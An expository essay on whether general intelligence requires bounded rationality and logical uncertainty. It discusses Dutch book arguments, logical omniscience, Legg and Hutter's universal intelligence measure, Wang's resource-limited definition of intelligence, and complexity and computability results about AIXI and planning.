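# Whether general intelligence requires bounded rationality and logical uncertainty

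## The ideal agent and three senses of "necessary"

A player can know every rule of chess and still not know whether White can force a win. The rules determine the answer, because chess is a finite game with no chance moves or hidden information. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in such a game either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would find out which is true of chess by following every possible line of play to its end, then working backwards from the final positions. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines. Nobody has carried out the procedure or found a shortcut that works.

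Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Its standard form does not account for this player, because it describes an ideal agent that maximises expected utility with coherent probabilities and needs no time or computing power to think. People, animals and machines all fall short of that. Bounded rationality is good decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory and computing power. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that reasoning or computation alone can settle, such as a digit of pi or the result of chess under perfect play. Whether general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, requires either of them depends a good deal on what "require" means. This section starts with the ideal agent because both ideas are departures from it.

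### Credences, utilities and updating

An ideal agent has a credence in every proposition, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number expressing how strongly the agent prefers it. It picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act A as

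EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

A walker with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Leaving it means either getting wet, with utility 0, or staying dry with free hands, with utility 10. The expected utility of leaving it is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the ideal walker takes the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If being encumbered has utility 4, getting wet 2, and staying dry with free hands 8, the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the ideal walker leaves it.

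The walker does not need to know what the weather will do. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the point that the expectation runs over the agent's own beliefs, so even perfect rationality does not demand omniscience about the world. What it demands is that the agent handle its ignorance properly, and this includes changing its mind in the right way when evidence arrives. The rule for that is Bayes' theorem:

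P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The new credence in a hypothesis H, after the agent has seen evidence E, depends on the old credence in H and on how strongly H led the agent to expect E. Suppose the walker sees a clear sky, and thinks that a clear sky has a probability of 0.2 before a wet afternoon and 0.7 before a dry one. Multiplying each probability by the old credence gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for rain and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for no rain, a total of 0.40. The new credence in rain is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, down from 0.6. On the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 7, so the walker leaves it.

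### Coherence and the Dutch book

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, no credence is negative, and a tautology, a sentence true because of its logical form, has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences.

The best-known argument that an agent should obey these laws is about betting. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. By those credences, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells the walker both tickets at those prices, exactly one will pay, so the walker spends $1.10 to receive $1 and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together guaranteeing a loss,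 is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The argument rests on a theorem that any breach of the laws of probability makes a Dutch book possible. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, which is roughly that an agent whose credences obey the laws is safe from Dutch books.

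The theorem is sound, but its bearing on rationality is disputed. An incoherent agent can avoid the guaranteed loss by declining to bet, and if a bookmaker took the other side of every wager, the same credences would guarantee the agent a profit. Defenders of the argument reply that the fault lies in the agent's evaluations, whether or not it ever loses money. The careless walker, for example, regards as fair two purchases that together cannot be fair. This version of the argument is better, but it assumes that credences affect the evaluation of bets in the way the theory supposes. It is also much more persuasive for credences about rain than for credences about mathematics.

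### How coherence brings logical omniscience

The implication rule follows from the laws of probability: if A implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B). B is true whenever A is, and may also be true without A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A), and the last term cannot be negative. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is raining hard than that it is raining.

Coherence does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true as a matter of logic and arithmetic. It therefore holds in every possibility, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". By the implication rule, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial, and the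 agent's credence in the claim must be 0. Either way, coherence rules out a credence of about 0.1, which is the natural answer for someone who has never looked the digit up, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour one.

The same is true of the chess player. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so a coherent agent that is certain of the rules is also certain of the answer. Such an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

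The ideal agent needs more or less omniscience depending on how the law about tautologies is written. Some versions require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), others about all logical truths, and others about all necessary truths. A real reasoner can't satisfy even the weakest version. A student halfway down a truth table is not yet sure that the formula is a tautology, and that doesn't seem irrational. Each additional letter doubles the number of rows, so the table for a formula with a hundred letters has about 10³⁰ rows.

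Updating also requires an agent to know what its hypotheses imply, as the Alignment Forum's entry on *logical uncertainty* points out, because Bayes' theorem uses P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. An astronomer with two rival theories of gravity cannot tell which one last night's observation of a planet supports until somebody has worked out where each theory predicts the planet should be.

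In such cases, the force of the Dutch book argument depends on what counts as a sure loss. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might give it a credence of 0.9, and would then think it fair to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. The sale is certain to lose 10 cents, but the seller has no way of foreseeing the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a "sure" loss must be foreseeable, an agent can violate the laws of probability over an unrecognised logical truth without exposing itself to a sure loss. Requiring instead that some mechanical test could always detect the loss still does not justify requiring full logical omniscience, because no general procedure decides which sentences are logical truths.

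A harder case for defenders of coherence is a person who knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 leaves her open to a sure loss. Guessing 0 or 1 might save her money, but 0.5 plainly reflects her evidence better. Defenders can reply that coherence binds only ideal agents, but then their theory has no advice for her. Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that the assumption of logical omniscience is widely agreed to be a problem for any account of bounded rationality, and that a satisfying way to drop it within a Bayesian framework is still lacking.

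### Logical and empirical uncertainty

The ideal agent can have any degree of uncertainty about whether it will rain, but it must be certain of every digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a program that an onlooker knows in full. The onlooker may still be unsure of the output for either of two reasons. The input may have come from a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which the onlooker has not calculated.

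Uncertainty about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can reduce. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which more thinking can reduce without new observations. In practice, agents often rely on other people or machines to do the thinking. In 2007, for example, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer used computers to establish that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. People who read the announcement learned this by observation, but it was a logical fact that had always followed from the rules.

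Logical uncertainty also responds to something very like evidence. White has scored between 52 and 56 percent in recorded chess since 1851, and draws become more common as the standard of play rises. Most experts conclude that White's advantage is too small to win against perfect defence. That inference seems reasonable, but it is not a proof. Mathematicians reason similarly. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, published in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many primes come in pairs two apart. Standard probability theory offers no guidance on how much to raise it, because the agent it describes already had a credence of 0 or 1 in the conjecture before Zhang began.

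Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster may lack a pressure reading from mid-ocean and also be waiting for a simulation to finish. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, hold that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. MIRI announced their paper on the subject in *New report* (2015).

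The ideal agent never has the forecaster's second problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of realistic agents, describes a character named Alexei who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. This requires him to store every game he could be playing.

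### Three senses of "necessary"

When we consider the ideal agent, the claim that intelligence requires bounded rationality and logical uncertainty separates into at least three claims, and someone can accept one and deny another.

The claim that intelligence requires limits may be about what "intelligence" means. Limits are necessary *by definition* if being intelligent partly means doing well with scarce time and memory. An agent that never had to economise would then not count as intelligent, however often it succeeded, much as someone copying from an answer key does not count as good at arithmetic. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments, an unlimited agent qualifies easily. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity, reflects this second definition. No experiment can decide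 between the definitions, so the choice depends on which concept is more useful.

Limits are necessary *by nature* if no possible agent escapes them, whatever we choose to call intelligent. Russell and Subramanian argue that selecting an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so agents that do the best thing at every instant "do not exist for non-trivial environments". They give the example of a chess program that may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Noughts and crosses is a trivial environment in this sense, because it has so few positions that a small program can store a perfect reply to each and have nothing left to work out. The claim must therefore concern agents whose environments are rich compared with their own resources. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to think that this includes any agent in the real world. Emmy, Alexei's counterpart, lives inside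 the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Whether such arguments cover every possible agent is a question for physics and the theory of computation.

Necessity *by design* concerns how a capable agent must work internally. An agent can be subject to logical uncertainty without representing it. One chess program might score the positions it can reach in the time allowed and play the move with the best score. A second might also estimate how likely that move is to survive a deeper search, and search for longer when the estimate is low. The same logical facts are unknown to both programs, but only the second has anything resembling a credence about them. The design claim is that an agent of sufficient generality and skill must resemble the second program. Someone who denies it can grant that every agent is limited and still hold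 that good habits, acquired through evolution or training, could be enough without any such estimate.

So the design claim does not follow from the claim about nature, but it does depend on it, because an agent with no logical uncertainty has none to represent. Facts about nature also do not determine how intelligence should be defined. Physicists define frictionless motion even though every surface has some friction, and the purest case under a definition of intelligence could likewise be an agent that nobody could build.

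### Why this matters for goals and beliefs

The formula for expected utility separates beliefs from goals, with P containing everything the agent believes and U everything it wants. If a walker comes to enjoy getting soaked, the utilities change, but the credence in rain can stay at 0.6. This separation is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Even for an ideal agent, though, the separation is less clean in Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, where, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, probabilities and utilities can be rescaled jointly without losing anything meaningful.

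Limits on computation also make it harder to separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. An agent that cannot follow a plan to its end has to evaluate some intermediate point. Shannon's design for a chess program, which he presented in 1949, did this by scoring positions. The score serves both as a belief that such positions tend to lead to wins and as a preference for them, and deeper search will change it. In chess, we can still distinguish the goal, which is checkmate, from the score, which is an estimate of progress toward it that further search corrects. But we can do this only because the rules state the goal separately and exactly. Other agents may have goals whose meaning takes work to discover, or goals expressed in a mistaken ontology, the set of things and properties in terms of which an agent describes the world. *Embedded Agency* lists the latter problem among the field's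 open problems.

If limits are only a feature of the agents we happen to know, the ideal agent is possible, and it shows that goals and beliefs can be cleanly separated. If every possible agent has limits, the formula that gives goals and beliefs separate places describes nothing that could exist outside trivial environments, and the case for separating them has to come from the study of limited agents. The design claim adds a complication, because a limited agent may be unsure of logical facts about what its own goals imply. Its credence about those facts is a belief, and revising it can change what the agent pursues.

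## Whether limited resources belong in the definition of intelligence

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, includes limits in the definition of intelligence, which is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already considered and rejected an earlier version of this definition. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of the resources it uses.

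### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a number. Their agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The goal is whatever the environment rewards, so chess becomes an environment that pays for checkmate. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

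where the sum runs over environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided that its total reward can never exceed 1.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program is written for a particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest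 hypothesis that fits the evidence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit at least some regularity in a great many environments.

AIXI gets the highest score because it maximises the quantity that the formula measures. An agent's score is proportional to the reward it can expect before it knows which environment it is in, if chance picks the environment with probabilities proportional to the weights. AIXI starts with those weights as its credences, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, so no agent can beat it on average. This result is not much of a discovery, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering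 of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI is uncomputable, but this does not affect its score, because the formula counts any rule that maps histories to actions as an agent, however it works. Slowness does not matter either, because the environment waits for the agent to move. Russell and Subramanian's extremely slow chess program would score as well as one that found the same moves in a second. A defender of the measure could put a clock into the environment and treat each second of silence as an action. Slow thinking would then reduce the agent's reward, and the definition still would not need to mention resources. Data efficiency is the only kind of efficiency the measure already captures, because an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting rewards sooner.

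### Limited and insufficient resources

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) sets out the three parts of Wang's condition. The system must be finite, with too little memory to store all its information and too little time to process it. It must work in real time, so that several tasks may be under way at once and one may interrupt another. And it must be open, meaning that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building the system.

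Having a finite memory is not enough to meet this condition. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang points out that when a disk is full, the user decides what to delete. If an algorithm needs three seconds to solve a problem, the user usually gets nothing after two seconds and nothing more by waiting seven. Most programs also cannot accept information that conflicts with what they already hold. Wang concludes that existing AI systems have limited resources, but enough of them for the goals they pursue, because they attempt nothing else. A pocket calculator is an extreme case, with very little memory but everything it needs for any sum that fits on its display.

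"Insufficient" therefore describes a relation between a system and the demands on it. The book also defines intelligence as a system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. This version differs from Legg and Hutter's definition mainly in its final phrase.

Wang's definition and Legg and Hutter's also differ on how much success matters. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), adaptation in Wang's sense refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system may make the fullest use of its resources and still fail. Legg and Hutter also allow for bad luck. They imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots those who do. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent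 answer. But their measure averages over environments, so a way of thinking that failed in nearly all of them would score badly however well it used its resources.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56 percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey. This is decent evidence that the definition fits the way many people use the word, but much weaker evidence that the concept is the more useful one.

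### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not require limited resources, whether or not such limits are a fundamental and unavoidable part of reality. If they are unavoidable, as Legg and Hutter suspect, every agent has them, so the requirement excludes nothing and is superfluous. If they are not, somebody might discover a new model of computation and use it to build machines vastly more powerful than today's. A definition that required limits would imply that those machines were not intelligent, however much they could do. Legg and Hutter think that this would be odd, and that the requirement would therefore be wrong.

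They support the second half with an example. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was much smaller. They say we do not normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses.

The first half of the argument works against a definition that requires only finite resources, but not against Wang's. His definition requires insufficient resources, which still excludes the calculator even if everything in the universe is finite.

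The second half of the argument is better, but it applies to fewer machines than Legg and Hutter suggest. A vastly more powerful machine would still have limits, and if people gave it problems that strained its capacities, it would satisfy Wang's condition as well as we do. Only an agent that never ran short of resources would fail. AIXI comes close, since it never lacks computing power, though it does lack knowledge of its environment. But the two sides disagree about whether it is odd to deny that AIXI is intelligent, so Legg and Hutter cannot use that oddity as a premise.

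The rat example is a problem for any measure of intelligence per unit of resource. Wang's basic condition doesn't distinguish the rat from the human, since both face more than they can handle. But *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that if two systems are otherwise equal, the one that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent. By that standard the rat is more intelligent than the human, so Legg and Hutter's intuition counts against it. The intuition is weaker when the resource is time, since many people would call a pupil who finishes an exam in half the time brighter than a classmate with the same marks.

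### Wang's reply

Wang grants that every theory idealises, but he argues that an idealisation should not remove a defining feature of its subject, and he considers limited resources a defining feature of intelligence. A theory of brakes, for example, cannot ignore friction, even though a theory of planetary orbits can. This argument will not persuade someone who doubts that limited resources are part of what defines intelligence.

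Wang describes AIXI as a theoretical model whose proponents hope to evaluate practical systems by how closely they approximate it. This makes most sense if a limited system becomes more like AIXI as its resources grow. Wang holds that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties and that limited systems do not necessarily converge to unlimited ones, regardless of which deserves to be called intelligent.

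He does not prove this, but there is a fair case for it. A limited system has to decide what to forget, which task to drop when another arrives, and when to stop thinking. AIXI never faces these decisions, because it keeps its whole history and considers every possible continuation, so studying it offers little guidance on them. Doubling a limited system's memory does not remove these decisions if the demands on the system also grow, as they may in an open environment.

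On the other side, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such an agent can use a lookup table to copy AIXI's actions for the first k steps, then do anything afterwards. In their version of the measure, rewards far in the future count for very little, so with a large enough k the agent scores almost as well as AIXI.

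Limited agents can therefore approach AIXI, at least in score. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no general procedure exists for filling in such tables, and the theorem does not establish how adding memory affects a given learning system. Wang claims only that convergence is not guaranteed, which is consistent with the theorem.

### The lookup table and the solved game

If the environment can send any of ten signals at each turn, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories after a hundred turns, and a full table needs an entry for each. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary table of this kind to argue against the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. His machine would look up all its replies, so it would pass without being intelligent.

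Legg and Hutter reject the argument for including limited resources in the definition of intelligence. An agent with a high score can, by definition, succeed in a wide range of environments, and they do not care whether it does so through a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table".

Wang's definition seems to give the opposite answer, because a table of AIXI's actions never runs short of resources while its entries last. Wang contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem, but the table is not instinctive in this sense. Each entry depends on the whole history, so the table may answer the same question differently after different experiences, and an observer would think it was learning.

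Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that an agent that relies on a lookup table fails if it faces even one environment outside the table. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, doubts that anyone could build a complete table for the physical world, because even an hour's walk through a city involves far too many interactions to compute in advance.

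Legg and Hutter can accept both points, since they claim only that the table would be intelligent if it existed. Much of the resistance to this claim probably comes from wondering who filled in the table. If someone had worked out all the entries, we would be inclined to credit that person with the intelligence rather than the table, but we cannot make that distinction by measuring performance alone.

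AI researchers complain of an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Wang thinks people are right to do so. He argues that solving a problem for the first time takes intelligence because nobody yet has sufficient knowledge and resources for it, whereas afterwards an ordinary computer can follow the known procedure. A checkers program, for example, can now secure at least a draw by following the solution that Schaeffer's team found. Thórisson counts this explanation of the AI effect in favour of Wang's definition.

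Under Legg and Hutter's measure, discovering a solution to a problem does not change the intelligence of any existing program. A checkers program scores low whether it computes its moves or looks them up, because it can only play checkers. So neither Legg and Hutter nor Wang regards the program as generally intelligent. They disagree about an agent that already has a solution to nearly every problem, which Legg and Hutter's measure would rate as extremely intelligent. On Wang's view, the agent would have few problems left that require intelligence.

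### Replies to Wang

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, press this point with what they call the Resilient Expert, a system that has built up so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, and the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and also keeps track of its own movements. It rarely if ever lacks what it needs to find its way, but its navigation seems intelligent. Wang has said that his condition applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task. Crosby and Shevlin respond that we can imagine an expert with ample resources in every domain that would still count as intelligent.

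Crosby and Shevlin also describe a Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothes. The composer adapts badly to scarcity but is plainly intelligent. The definition seems to leave out both kinds of agent, so they propose giving success at complex tasks a larger role while keeping insufficiency as the central theme.

The composer is the less convincing of the two examples, because nobody has an algorithm for great symphonies and so even an excellent composer has insufficient knowledge for the task. The Resilient Expert is a real difficulty, but extending its resources to every domain makes it much like the giant table or AIXI, and people who disagree about those will probably disagree about the expert.

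Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as "a" definition of AI but not as "the" definition, because he thinks the field benefits from having several. He adds that readers cannot tell what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means without Wang's two and a half pages of explanation. This criticism is fair by Wang's own standards, since one of his four criteria for a good definition is that it should draw a sharp boundary.

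Thórisson is the most sympathetic of these critics and calls Wang's definition the most important proposed to date. But he finds "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would replace it with "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or somebody else can impose arbitrary conditions, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or finishing before noon. These conditions are much the same as goals, so his change brings Wang's definition closer to Legg and Hutter's.

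### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's definition has its own problem, because its ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. For some purposes the choice hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a switch could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

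Leike and Hutter later showed how much AIXI's behaviour can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that proceeds as usual while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates. If the policy is to do nothing, an AIXI built on this machine starts with a high credence in that world, so it does nothing unless it already expects almost no reward from continuing. While it does nothing, its observations are the same whether or not the punishment is real, so it never gets evidence against the punishment. In a bit-prediction task, an AIXI of this kind can keep following a rule that is right a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time.

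An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine's weights give a score close to the maximum. AIXI is guaranteed to get the highest score only when the same machine supplies both its credences and the measure's weights.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and the proofs do not show that every AIXI is stupid. But no one has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. Bennett attributes the problem to the interpreter between AIXI and its world. In his alternative, the agent is part of the world and prefers the least specific rules that fit its examples. He offers a proof that this is optimal and computable when a finite set of programs describes the task, though the computation is still very demanding.

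In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to weighting environments by simplicity because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. If they are right, agreeing on a reference machine would not be enough to justify the ranking.

The result weakens the idea that AIXI is a single fixed ideal against which we can measure everything else. It does not show that Wang is right about resources, because AIXI's problem comes from its starting credences, and more computing power would not fix it.

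### Resources as part of the measurement

*The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint by Majumdar (2026), avoids the dilemma by defining artificial general intelligence only relative to a resource budget, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks and a measure of performance. The budget covers computation, memory, training samples, time and the use of outside tools. An agent might therefore qualify if it has a year per task but not if it has only an hour.

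This approach handles Legg and Hutter's examples rather well. The vastly more powerful machine can still be intelligent, with a larger budget. The rat and the human have the same abilities, but the rat achieves them within a smaller budget, and we can report this without deciding which of them is cleverer. If we drop the budget and weight tasks by simplicity, we recover something close to Legg and Hutter's measure. The drawback of this approach is that it no longer gives us a single scale of general intelligence. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop an agent from counting as general, so anyone who claims that an agent is general must specify the distribution as well as the budget.

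Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, goes further and rejects "universal intelligence" as an abstraction. Li defines intelligence relative to an agent that could physically exist, with finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to its environment. That makes limits necessary by definition, but Li justifies the definition with the physical claim that an unbounded agent would need infinite energy and infinite size. Dominitz and Manski do not define intelligence relative to resources, though they say a decision maker should eliminate inferior options "provided that they can be determined without cost".

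Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence does not require limited resources. Wang's does, so under his definition AIXI is not generally intelligent. Both sides can agree on everything AIXI would do and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Choosing between the definitions cannot settle whether any agent could have enough resources for everything it might face, or how an agent without enough should use what it has.

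## Whether any agent could escape computational limits

The argument that no agent could have enough computing power for everything it might face has two premises. The first is that choosing ideally in a rich environment takes more computation than any physical system can perform, and the second is that every agent is a physical system. If both are true, every agent in a rich environment falls short of the ideal agent of decision theory.

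The argument is about choosing well reliably, since an agent can sometimes make the best choice without doing the computation, as a beginner may stumble on the winning move in chess. It does not specify how rich an environment has to be, and several objections to it depend on what "rich" means.

Separate results, rather than a single theorem, support the premise about computation. They concern the work an ideal agent has to do, which includes updating its credences, planning, and learning about an unknown world.

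### Calculating probabilities

An agent with many connected beliefs can organise them in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with arrows to each variable from those that directly influence it and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A doctor's network might have an arrow from smoking to bronchitis and another from bronchitis to coughing. When a patient coughs, the doctor wants the new probability of bronchitis. The most direct method is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of values that include a cough, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no variable added to the network.

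Better algorithms avoid most of this work in many networks. But in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, Cooper (1990) proved that exact calculation is NP-hard for networks in general. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, such as deciding whether some row of a truth table makes a formula true. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them.

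We can see the connection by turning a formula into a network. Each letter of the formula becomes a fair coin, and one further variable is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this variable is true is above zero if and only if some row of the truth table makes the formula true. An agent that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any given formula has such a row. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it, so Cooper's result supports the premise only if they are right.

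Dagum and Luby (1994), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, extended the result to approximate answers. Suppose an alarm always sounds if a formula with 100 letters is true, and otherwise sounds with a probability of only 2⁻²⁰⁰. When the alarm sounds, if even one of the 2¹⁰⁰ rows of the truth table makes the formula true, that row is about 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as a false alarm, so the formula is almost certainly true. If no row does, the probability is 0. An agent with even a rough approximation, good enough to tell an answer near 1 from one near 0, would therefore know whether any row makes the formula true.

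This example relies on an extremely small probability. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) notes that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without such small probabilities, the paper gives a fast approximation algorithm based on random sampling.

### Planning

If an agent can always see the full state of its environment, it can calculate the best plan in time that grows moderately with the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning becomes much harder when the agent sees only part of the state, as a poker player does. Even with a deadline, the problem is then at least as hard as everything in NP, and probably harder. They also showed that an efficient program most likely could not carry out the best plan in general,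 even if someone had unlimited time to prepare the program. A lookup table could do so, but it would have to be extremely large.

Some planning problems with no deadline are undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether such a problem has a plan with more than a given chance of success. A faster computer would not help, and the result does not depend on any unproved assumption about NP.

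### AIXI and near-optimal choice

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can choose AIXI's actions. If such a program existed, a programmer could build an environment that runs a copy of it, gives no reward while the agent acts as the copy does, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, including this one, say one in a million. After enough steps without reward, AIXI would expect less than a millionth of the maximum from continuing to act as the program does. But it would expect at least a millionth from doing something else, because this environment would then give the maximum reward. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program chooses AIXI's actions.

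Some uncomputable questions still have an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and the right answer if it runs for long enough. To find out whether a program ever halts, for example, we can run it and answer "no" until it halts and "yes" afterwards. The answer is eventually right, but while it is still "no" we cannot tell whether it will change. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as usually defined, lacks even an anytime algorithm. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and confirming an exact tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values.

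They then relax the problem by accepting any action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best. With a small change to how AIXI values futures that might end, this version has an anytime algorithm. It is still uncomputable, so the agent cannot in general know when it has thought for long enough. By contrast, an agent that already knows the true probabilities of a computable environment can compute a near-optimal policy, though the calculation may take too long to be useful. Near-optimal choice is uncomputable for AIXI because it must learn which of all the computable environments it is in.

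### Doing well in the long run

A less demanding standard allows the agent any number of early mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the future reward it will get and the most it could get shrinks to zero. Even an agent that ruins itself on the first step meets this standard from then on, because no later action could do any better.

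Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent that discounts future rewards in any of the usual ways can meet this standard in all deterministic computable environments. For example, in an environment where going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives nothing, an agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of downward steps. A second environment could be identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of downward steps would make every later step down give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it keeps getting at most 1/2 when it could have had at least 3/4.

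The agent in the proof fails because it has stopped exploring, and an uncomputable agent would fail in the same way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid this failure by having the agent explore at random. The probability of exploring falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops for good. They prove that their agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events, as long as it does not become more and more farsighted over time.

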